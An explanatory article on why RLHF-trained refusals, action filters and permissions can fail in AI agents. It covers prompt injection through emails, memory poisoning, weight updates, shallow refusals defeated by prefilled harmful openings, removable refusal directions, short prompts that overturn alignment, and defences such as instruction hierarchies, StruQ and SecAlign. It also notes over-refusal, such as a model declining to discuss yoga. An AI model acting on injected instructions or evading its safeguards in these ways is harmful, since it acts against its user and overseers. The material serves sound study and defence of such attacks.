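# The limits of RLHF guardrails and action filters under prompt injection, memory corruption and model updates

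## Trained safeguards, action filters and the agents they protect

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that generate text. The companies that build them rely mainly on two protections against harm. They train the model to behave well, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they add filters that block harmful text or actions. A few years ago most people used these models only as chatbots, which could do harm only through what they wrote. Developers have since connected models to email accounts, file systems and web browsers, where a model can do damage by sending messages or deleting files, so the reliability of the training and the filters now matters much more. Both can become less reliable when the model reads text that an attacker wrote, when its stored notes are wrong, and when a developer changes the model.

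### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first pretrain every language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This training does not favour helpful or harmless answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and described how they turned it into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Their procedure begins with a warm-up, called step 0 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. RLHF proper then takes three steps.

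The developer first collects comparisons between model answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly for their ability to spot harmful output, and had them rank four to nine model answers to each prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the full dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

Next the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. This second language model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, and OpenAI trained it to give the higher number to the answer the contractors preferred. It approximates the contractors' preferences fairly well. In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models picked the same winner as the contractors whose rankings they were trained on about 72% of the time, and the same winner as contractors whose rankings they had never seen about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with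 each other about 73% of the time.

Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because training for the score alone would lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

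Refusals come out of the same process as good manners. If the contractors prefer an answer that declines to help with a burglary, the reward model comes to score such refusals highly, and the language model shifts towards them. Nobody writes a rule into the program. A safe behaviour that exists only as a tendency in the weights is a trained safeguard, and its content depends a good deal on who did the ranking and what instructions they had. Ouyang and colleagues were candid about this. Their method, they wrote, fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. During training they put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something potentially harmful; only in the final evaluations did they ask contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also gave up on asking whether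 an answer was "potentially harmful", because that took too much guessing about how someone would use it. (The same difficulty returns with agents. Whether an email does harm depends on who receives it.)

Some variants of RLHF keep the three steps but change where the comparisons come from. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, replaced human judgements of harm with around ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times, and the researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. For the reinforcement stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. Those picks, mixed with human comparisons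 for helpfulness, trained the reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. The researchers were partly responding to a problem with Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had become evasive because crowdworkers rated evasive answers highly. They wanted an assistant that would decline and explain why.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution includes "hard constraints", among them a ban on helping with bioweapons. Although the document calls this ban "hard", in the model it is a trained tendency like the others, presumably a strong one.

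### One pass through an agent's loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, takes in the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. The agent's four components are the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach there).

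A model can only produce output for other software to act on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. A developer can put a check between the request and the operation.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, send messages and delete files. The user asks it to find this month's invoice from the printing company, forward it to the accountant, and delete the old drafts in the invoices folder.

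The software first assembles the model's context, which is the text the model will read. The context starts with the system prompt, where the developer sets out the assistant's role and rules, such as asking before deleting anything important. Tool descriptions come next, followed by the user's request. A text filter, a separate classifier that flags or blocks text entering or leaving a model, can inspect the request at this point.

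The model responds with a tool call to search the inbox for invoices. Before the search runs, an action filter can examine the call and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. The software can also check the call against fixed permissions. The search changes nothing, so it goes through. It finds four emails, and the software adds them to the context, perhaps after another filter has scanned them. The context now contains words written by strangers alongside the developer's rules and the user's request.

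On the next round, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the four emails, and the model requests to forward one of them to the accountant. This call goes through the same checks, but a mistake matters more because nobody can reliably take back a sent message. On a later round, the model requests to delete three drafts. The trained safeguard has been operating throughout, since the model's weights produced every one of these requests. A well-trained model might pause before deleting and ask whether the user still needs a draft dated yesterday. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause.

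Before it finishes, the assistant saves the accountant's address and a note that the user wants invoices forwarded every month. An agent's persistent memory consists of notes and records like these, which it stores and reads again in later sessions. In the design described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model saves a note by making another tool call that asks to create a file, and the developer's application stores the file. At the start of a later task, the model checks its memory directory and reads what is there. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

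### Three kinds of safeguard

The checks in that loop differ in what determines their outcome. In a trained safeguard, it is the model's own weights. The advantage is that the safeguard is present wherever the model is used, including in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But training works by making the safe response more likely, and nobody can inspect the weights to confirm that the model will always respond safely.

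A filter moves the decision to a separate classifier, usually another model. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files, but people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which one classifier screens what the agent reads and another judges proposed actions before they run. A blocked action comes back to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and turns to a human. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was making this the standard setting for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. In the email assistant, such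 a filter should let the agent forward one invoice to the accountant but block it from forwarding the entire inbox to an unfamiliar address. To tell the two apart, the filter has to compare the action with what the user asked for, and it can get that wrong.

The program that runs an agent enforces permission rules without relying on the model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains how users write allow, ask and deny rules for the agent's tools. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so an allow rule can't override them, and a rule that denies a whole tool normally removes that tool from the model's context. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts, but they don't change what Claude Code permits.

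An instruction such as "Ask before deleting files" can be implemented as two kinds of safeguard. In the system prompt, it depends on the model's trained tendency to follow instructions. As an ask rule on the delete tool, it makes the software hold the deletion until a person approves it, whatever reasons the model has produced for going ahead. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the arrangement to customer service. A company gives rules to an employee who can issue refunds, but it expects that some customer will eventually mislead the employee, so its payment system limits how much any one customer can receive. The security principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its task needs, rests on similar reasoning.

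Permissions don't check whether an action fits what the user wanted, though. A rule that lets the assistant write to the accountant also lets it send the accountant the wrong attachment. Judging that takes a person or a model, so real products combine different kinds of safeguards. Claude Code's auto mode uses a fixed list to allow file reads, allows edits inside the project folder without a classifier call, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. A confirmation prompt also combines safeguards, since the software guarantees that the question appears and a person judges the action.

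### Prompt injection, memory corruption and model updates

Prompt injection changes the text that the model reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by getting instructions into the conversation. For the email assistant, that third party could be anyone who knows the user's address. Suppose one of the four emails contains both an invoice and a request aimed at the assistant. If the model acts on that request as though the user had made it, the injection has worked without changing the weights or the permissions.

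Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, traces the problem to developers combining trusted instructions and untrusted input into one text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. OpenAI, borrowing terms from security engineering, says an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The assistant's inbox is a source, and its ability to send mail is a sink. If the assistant can't send or delete mail, an attacker can still use an injected instruction to distort its summary of the inbox, but has far fewer capabilities to exploit.

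People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" applied to jailbreaking. Some writers still use the term "direct injection" for cases where a user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of how agents go wrong, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) separate the two by their effect, with a jailbreak yielding harmful content and an injection making the model disregard its original instructions. Separating them by who the attacker is gives a clearer distinction. A filter that looks for dangerous content, such as instructions for a weapon, is aimed at jailbreaks. It can miss an injection that makes an assistant forward ten emails, because forwarding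 email is an ordinary task and the content need not look dangerous. The forwarding is wrong only because the user never asked for it.

Memory corruption changes what the agent carries over from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, and that only instructions written by the user and notes written by Claude carry knowledge between sessions. An error in those files therefore carries into every later session that reads them. The agent may have misunderstood the user and saved a false note, or an attacker may have planted one, which is called memory poisoning. Prompt injection is one way to plant such a note, for example through a malicious email, but the note remains after the user deletes the email.

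Memory corruption also includes lost content, which can happen without an attacker. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software has to cut or summarise the older part, and Wibowo and Polyzos point out that a summary may omit a subtle safety constraint. If the user said in March never to touch the contracts folder, and the stored summary kept only the finished tasks, the assistant starts work in June without that instruction.

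A model update changes the model's weights through further training, compression (storing the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run) or replacement by a new version. A hardware fault can also alter stored weights, but this weight corruption is accidental, so it isn't an update. After either kind of change, the assistant may behave differently even if its context and memory are identical, because the trained safeguard exists only in the weights.

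Model updates affect the software around the model less directly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) observes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do without help, and that those assumptions become outdated as the model becomes more capable. When a vendor swaps the model behind the email assistant, the permission rules stay the same, although whoever wrote them probably had the old model's behavior in mind. A filter's classifier is often a language model too (auto mode's action filter ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it), and a vendor may update it on a different schedule from the agent it checks.

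## What preference training changes inside a model

In the last step of RLHF, a developer trains the language model against the reward model. This step has an exact mathematical form with a known solution, which helps explain how a model can refuse a harmful request almost every time in one setting and comply in another without any change to its weights.

### The objective and its solution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the developer's goal as finding the model p that maximises

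E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model p₀ is the language model before this step, normally after the warm-up on human-written answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from the trained model, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the trained model near the reference.

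The best possible p is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), which grows quickly with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of p from this solution. Z(x) doesn't depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals the solution, so no other p does better.

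*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for whole agent trajectories, so in principle the formula covers an email assistant's sequence of tool calls as well as a chatbot's single answer.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Researchers still start from the same objective and solution, as Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They also show that the reward may not favour safety. When they trained a model on Dolci, a commonly used open set of preference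 comparisons, it became less resistant to jailbreaks.

Since exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward, training can make an answer less likely but not impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay call this kind of training "support-preserving" in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026). They also put filters around a range of current models and found that the rate of harmful output fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that the actual rate stays above zero, because they identified harmful output by keywords, and a keyword rule that flags some harmless answers could produce a plateau by itself.

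### An example with two answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a request, one harmful and one safe, and the reference model gives the harmful one 20% of the time. The odds of the harmful answer are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose also that the safe answer's reward is higher by 6β. Training then multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−6), or about 1/403, which lowers them to 0.00062, a probability of about 0.06%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, because adding the same amount to both multiplies both answers' weights and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

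The same request could also appear in a different context, perhaps after a long document, where the reference model would give the harmful answer 99% of the time. The odds before training are then 99, and multiplying by exp(−6) gives 0.245, a chance of about 20%. The new context raises the odds by a factor of 396 and training lowers them by a factor of 403, so the trained model is about as likely to give the harmful answer here as the reference model was in the ordinary context.

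This calculation assumes that the learned gap of 6β carries over to the new context, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and a real model has to generalise from its training prompts. If the gap shrinks to 3β in the new context, the chance of harm there is 83%. A gap of 30β that did carry over would keep the chance to about one in a hundred billion. Harm that is never impossible can therefore still be very unlikely, if the gap is large and holds where the model is used. Theoretical guarantees tend not to extend beyond the contexts covered in training. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), for example, derives an upper bound on harm after training, but only for inputs within the range that the training covered.

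In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with more and more examples of an unwanted behaviour and measured how quickly Llama 3.1 8B picked it up before and after its instruction training. The training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour but didn't stop the model from learning it from the prompt. With enough examples, the fitted probability that the model was in the unsafe mode levelled off near its maximum in both versions. A fixed gap in starting probability would produce this pattern, since enough evidence in the context eventually outweighs it.

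Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Arora and colleagues found that DPO changed more than the starting probabilities in small models trained on artificial data. Other curves also fitted their data about as well as the Bayesian one, so they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

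*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from combining two influences. The researchers gave models examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and also shifted the models' internal activity towards it. On yes-or-no questions, the two influences added up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The researchers' formula predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Addition in log-odds produces sudden switches because a probability barely moves while the log-odds are far below zero, then climbs steeply as they approach it. The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and yes-or-no questions are a simple case, so the gap may not carry over this neatly to the largest models.

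### A theorem about prompts that undo alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result about contexts that overcome training. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has entered a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

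- The weight α is above zero.
- The average score of text from P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than d in log terms. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, but it has nothing to do with the β in RLHF.)

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and the prompt needs a length of only

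(1/d) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The mechanism is the same as in the two-answer example. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of that component by roughly exp(d), so a few sentences can make up for a tiny starting weight. Making α a thousand times smaller lengthens the prompt by only 6.9/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues' rough estimates for Llama models put log(1/α) between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. Even with the values least favourable to an attacker, which make α about one in ten trillion, the formula gives about seven sentences for an ε of 0.1.

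The result extends to some common precautions. A protective system prompt increases the amount of text an attacker needs in proportion to the prompt's length. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/d sentences to that amount. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies become part of the context, so the attacker has to supply more text.

Anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts on paper, so the mixture assumption is easy to satisfy. The theory also assumes that one part stays bad under every prompt and never becomes hard to tell from the other, which is a much stronger requirement. Nobody can extract such parts from a real model to check, so as a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness. They then fed text from that copy to the original chat model.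 The original's behaviour turned negative after roughly three sentences, about as the theory predicted, and the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

This is decent evidence for the mechanism, at least for mild traits in a 2023 model. But the theorem covers only the model's next sentence, and it shows that a prompt exists without showing that an attacker can easily find it. It also doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely, or a system with a separate filter around the model. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was five times higher for the chat model than for the version without alignment training, so RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text.

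### Refusals that depended on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affected how a model's answer began. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, in versions with and without safety training. The safety-trained versions opened with one of a few stock refusal phrases about 96% of the time. The researchers also compared the probabilities the two versions gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in harmful answers, and most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

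Those few tokens strongly affected whether the rest of the answer was harmful. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal. When they started the safety-trained Llama model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens 57.0%. They called this dependence on the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment".

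Their explanation is that training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. Human demonstrators don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

Later work looked for a cause in the learning process. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the rest follows almost automatically, so later tokens receive only a weak learning signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds weaker signals at later positions, but attributes them partly to the influence of early tokens on every prediction after them.

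Qi and colleagues showed that a modest amount of training could fix much of the problem. They wrote 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained the Llama model on these along with ordinary requests. The success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the forty-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks that optimise a string of text added to the request still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a standard competitor falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

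*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) obtained deeper refusals by training in stages. This roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe answers across three models compared with standard DPO. Average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. This suggests that the shallowness came from particular training methods and that developers can reduce it.

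Another repair is to have the model reason about safety before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before replying. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. Replies still depended heavily on the decision, since overwriting it made them safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. *RAPO* (2026), which also trains models to reason about safety, proves in a simplified setting that when a prompt mixes a harmful goal with k harmless concepts, the amount of safety reasoning needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. A model that gives every request the same brief check would therefore do worse when a harmful goal is mixed with many harmless concepts.

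### One direction for refusal, or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. The researchers compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction, a particular pattern of change across the activations, that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

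Removing the direction left most other abilities intact. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The system prompt still affected compliance in some models. With its default system prompt, the altered Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% of harmful requests, compared with 79.9% without it, while Qwen 7B complied with most of them either way. In one small model, an attack string suppressed the direction itself until the activations for harmful requests resembled those for harmless ones, although Arditi and colleagues studied only one string. They cautioned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

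Researchers have since confirmed that such directions exist, but a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a model's representation of harm from its tendency to refuse, and found that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grew stronger as a harmful answer went on. The researchers could read this signal most clearly by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Developers could use such a signal to stop an answer partway through.

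*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those due to a missing ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all the kinds, with additions specific to each. Removing directions left several components of refusal in place.

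The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the view that safety training makes shallow changes in selected models and settings, but doesn't establish that training after pretraining changes only style. A refusal mechanism that researchers can locate might be one part of what makes a model safe.

### Unfamiliar contexts and small changes to the weights

If a trained safeguard is mostly a shift in the odds between answers that the model could already give, it should be sensitive to context. An unfamiliar context, even one that doesn't look hostile, can raise the odds of the harmful answer, shrink the gap that training created, or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse less when a multiple-choice question on hazardous knowledge must be answered with a single letter. That fits earlier work on shallow refusals, since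 a one-letter answer leaves no room for the words that usually open a refusal.

For the email assistant, the unfamiliar context could be an invoice containing a request to forward the whole inbox. In a model's training data, text that asks for an action often comes before that action, so the request probably makes forwarding more likely. Developers can train a model on such cases to widen the gap there, but they can't include every email someone might write.

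By the same reasoning, the model should be sensitive to changes in its weights, which store the learned gap. In the two-answer example, halving the gap from 6β to 3β raises the chance of harm in the ordinary context from 0.06% to 1.2%. In a test of 330 prompts like that one, the expected number of harmful answers would rise from about 0.2 to 4, an increase a developer could easily miss. In the unfamiliar context, the same change raises the chance of harm from 20% to 83%.

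A small change could plausibly have this effect because, at least in the open models of 2024, refusal depended heavily on a few opening tokens and a small part of the activations. Further training can change both, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples altered the first tokens most. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass tests of its inputs and outputs and still become misaligned after a single training update, but it does not show that such models are common. Ordinary fine-tuning, compression or a flipped bit might miss the sensitive places, and only measurements on real models can establish how often they miss them.

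## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train a model on emails and web pages that contain injected instructions, so that it strongly favors safe answers over harmful ones in those contexts too. Since 2024, researchers have tried this in several ways and made models much more resistant to simple attacks. They have also found that a model can overgeneralize from these examples and start ignoring its user's instructions.

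### One sequence for instructions and data

The email assistant's context contains the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email. Software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, adding marker tokens that show where each message starts and what kind it is. The model computes the probability of the next token from the whole sequence. The markers affect the output only because the model learned to respond to them during training, and nothing in the architecture gives a system prompt priority over an email.

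In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could leave instructions in text that an application was likely to retrieve, and named this attack indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would type into the chat directly. One of the targets Greshake's team tested was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on that page could steer the model even when they were invisible to the user. The team argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted page is a lot like running an untrusted program.

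Older systems also mixed commands with data. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone down the line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people used it to make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases addressed SQL injection in a similar way, with an interface that takes the command and the user's text as separate inputs. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and proposes the same remedy for language models. But a language model still reads everything as one sequence, so it has to learn the separation. Ordinary instruction training works against this because it teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input.

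### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes that models rank instructions by their source, with the developer's system message at the top, the user's messages below it and tool results at the bottom. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if the user asks it to. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

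To make training data for compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues had a model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. They placed the pieces at different ranks, and the correct answer was the one the model would give to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To get realistic injections in search results, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to confuse the target model. They then trained the target model to answer as if the results contained no injections.

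The simplified training policy for web pages and tool results was to ignore every instruction in them. An email assistant trained this way shouldn't act on a request in an email, even one the user would have been happy with, unless the user asks it to.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was up to 63% more robust to the main attacks tested, and up to 34% more robust to kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, helped much less. The trained model also more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

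Researchers have since made the conflicts in the training data more varied. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, with an attacker model that keeps probing the model being trained, on tasks simple enough for a program to grade. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier datasets neglected cases where two messages set competing goals, and that adding such cases made models follow the ranking better in realistic use. This seems relevant to injection, since an attacker usually wants a different task done. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and weights training by the seriousness of each violation, treating violations at the top level as the most serious.

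### Separate channels for data

StruQ has only two ranks, instructions and data, and combines software with training. The software takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs and joins them with reserved marker tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that spells out one of those markers, repeating until none remain. An attacker therefore can't insert a real marker, regardless of what the model has learned.

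The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues started with models that had no instruction training and trained them on a standard set of instructions, data and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they altered only the examples that included data, adding an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In about half of these altered examples, they also put a fake reply before the added instruction, so that the original task looked finished. The target was always the answer to the trusted instruction. If the trusted instruction is to say whether an email is a sales pitch, the model should answer yes or no, even when the email ends with a different request.

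On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, StruQ reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks from as high as 96% to at most 2%, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded more than half the time.

### Preferring the right answer to the injected one

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced this remaining weakness to StruQ's training, which makes the right answer more likely but never directly makes the injected answer less likely. The two are nearly the same for a classifier with a few possible outputs, but a language model has an enormous number of possible answers, so raising one answer's probability may do little to lower another's.

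SecAlign trains a model to prefer the answer to the trusted instruction over the answer to an injected one. In one of its examples, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers but ends with an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Because the same rule applies to every example, nobody has to rank the answers, and a program can build the whole dataset by joining pieces of existing examples.

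The training uses DPO, which minimises

−log σ( β · log[p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log[p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the injected prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one, while p, p₀ and β mean the same as in the RLHF objective. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Rearranging the formula for RLHF's ideal solution shows that β · log(p/p₀) equals the reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the subtraction, so the expression inside σ is the reward gap between the two answers. The gap starts at zero, where the loss is about 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the gap widens. SecAlign sets β to 0.1, so a gap of 1 already divides the odds of the injected answer, relative to the right one, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

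In tests on Llama-7B, the average log probability of answers that followed the injected instructions was about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the study's strongest attacks succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 1% and 27%. Answer quality on a general test didn't fall.

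### Shortcuts in the training data

The loss goes down whenever the gap widens on the training examples, whichever feature of the prompt the model uses to widen it. StruQ and SecAlign both put the injected instruction at the end of the data. A model could do equally well on those examples by learning to ignore instructions in the data or by learning to ignore whatever instruction comes last. Researchers call the second kind of solution shortcut learning.

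Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. Llama 3 with StruQ rejected 6% of the MMLU questions when they came first and 90% when they came second, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 5%. The rejection rate for Mistral with SecAlign rose from about 1% to almost 90%.

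The Llama figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues' template for Llama put the second question in the slot for untrusted data, where StruQ trains a model not to follow instructions. They also counted any missing answer as a rejection. A model that skipped the second question was arguably behaving as trained, although the system prompt asked for both answers. The scores for the undefended models came from questions asked one at a time, so they aren't directly comparable with the defended models' scores.

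The Mistral results are harder to dismiss, because both questions were in the user's part of the prompt. But the original SecAlign format for Mistral separates the instruction from the data with only a space. If Li and colleagues used the same format, the model had little except position to tell the two apart. In a fairer comparison, they gave 173 prompts with five questions each to the original Mistral model and to its StruQ version. The original kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

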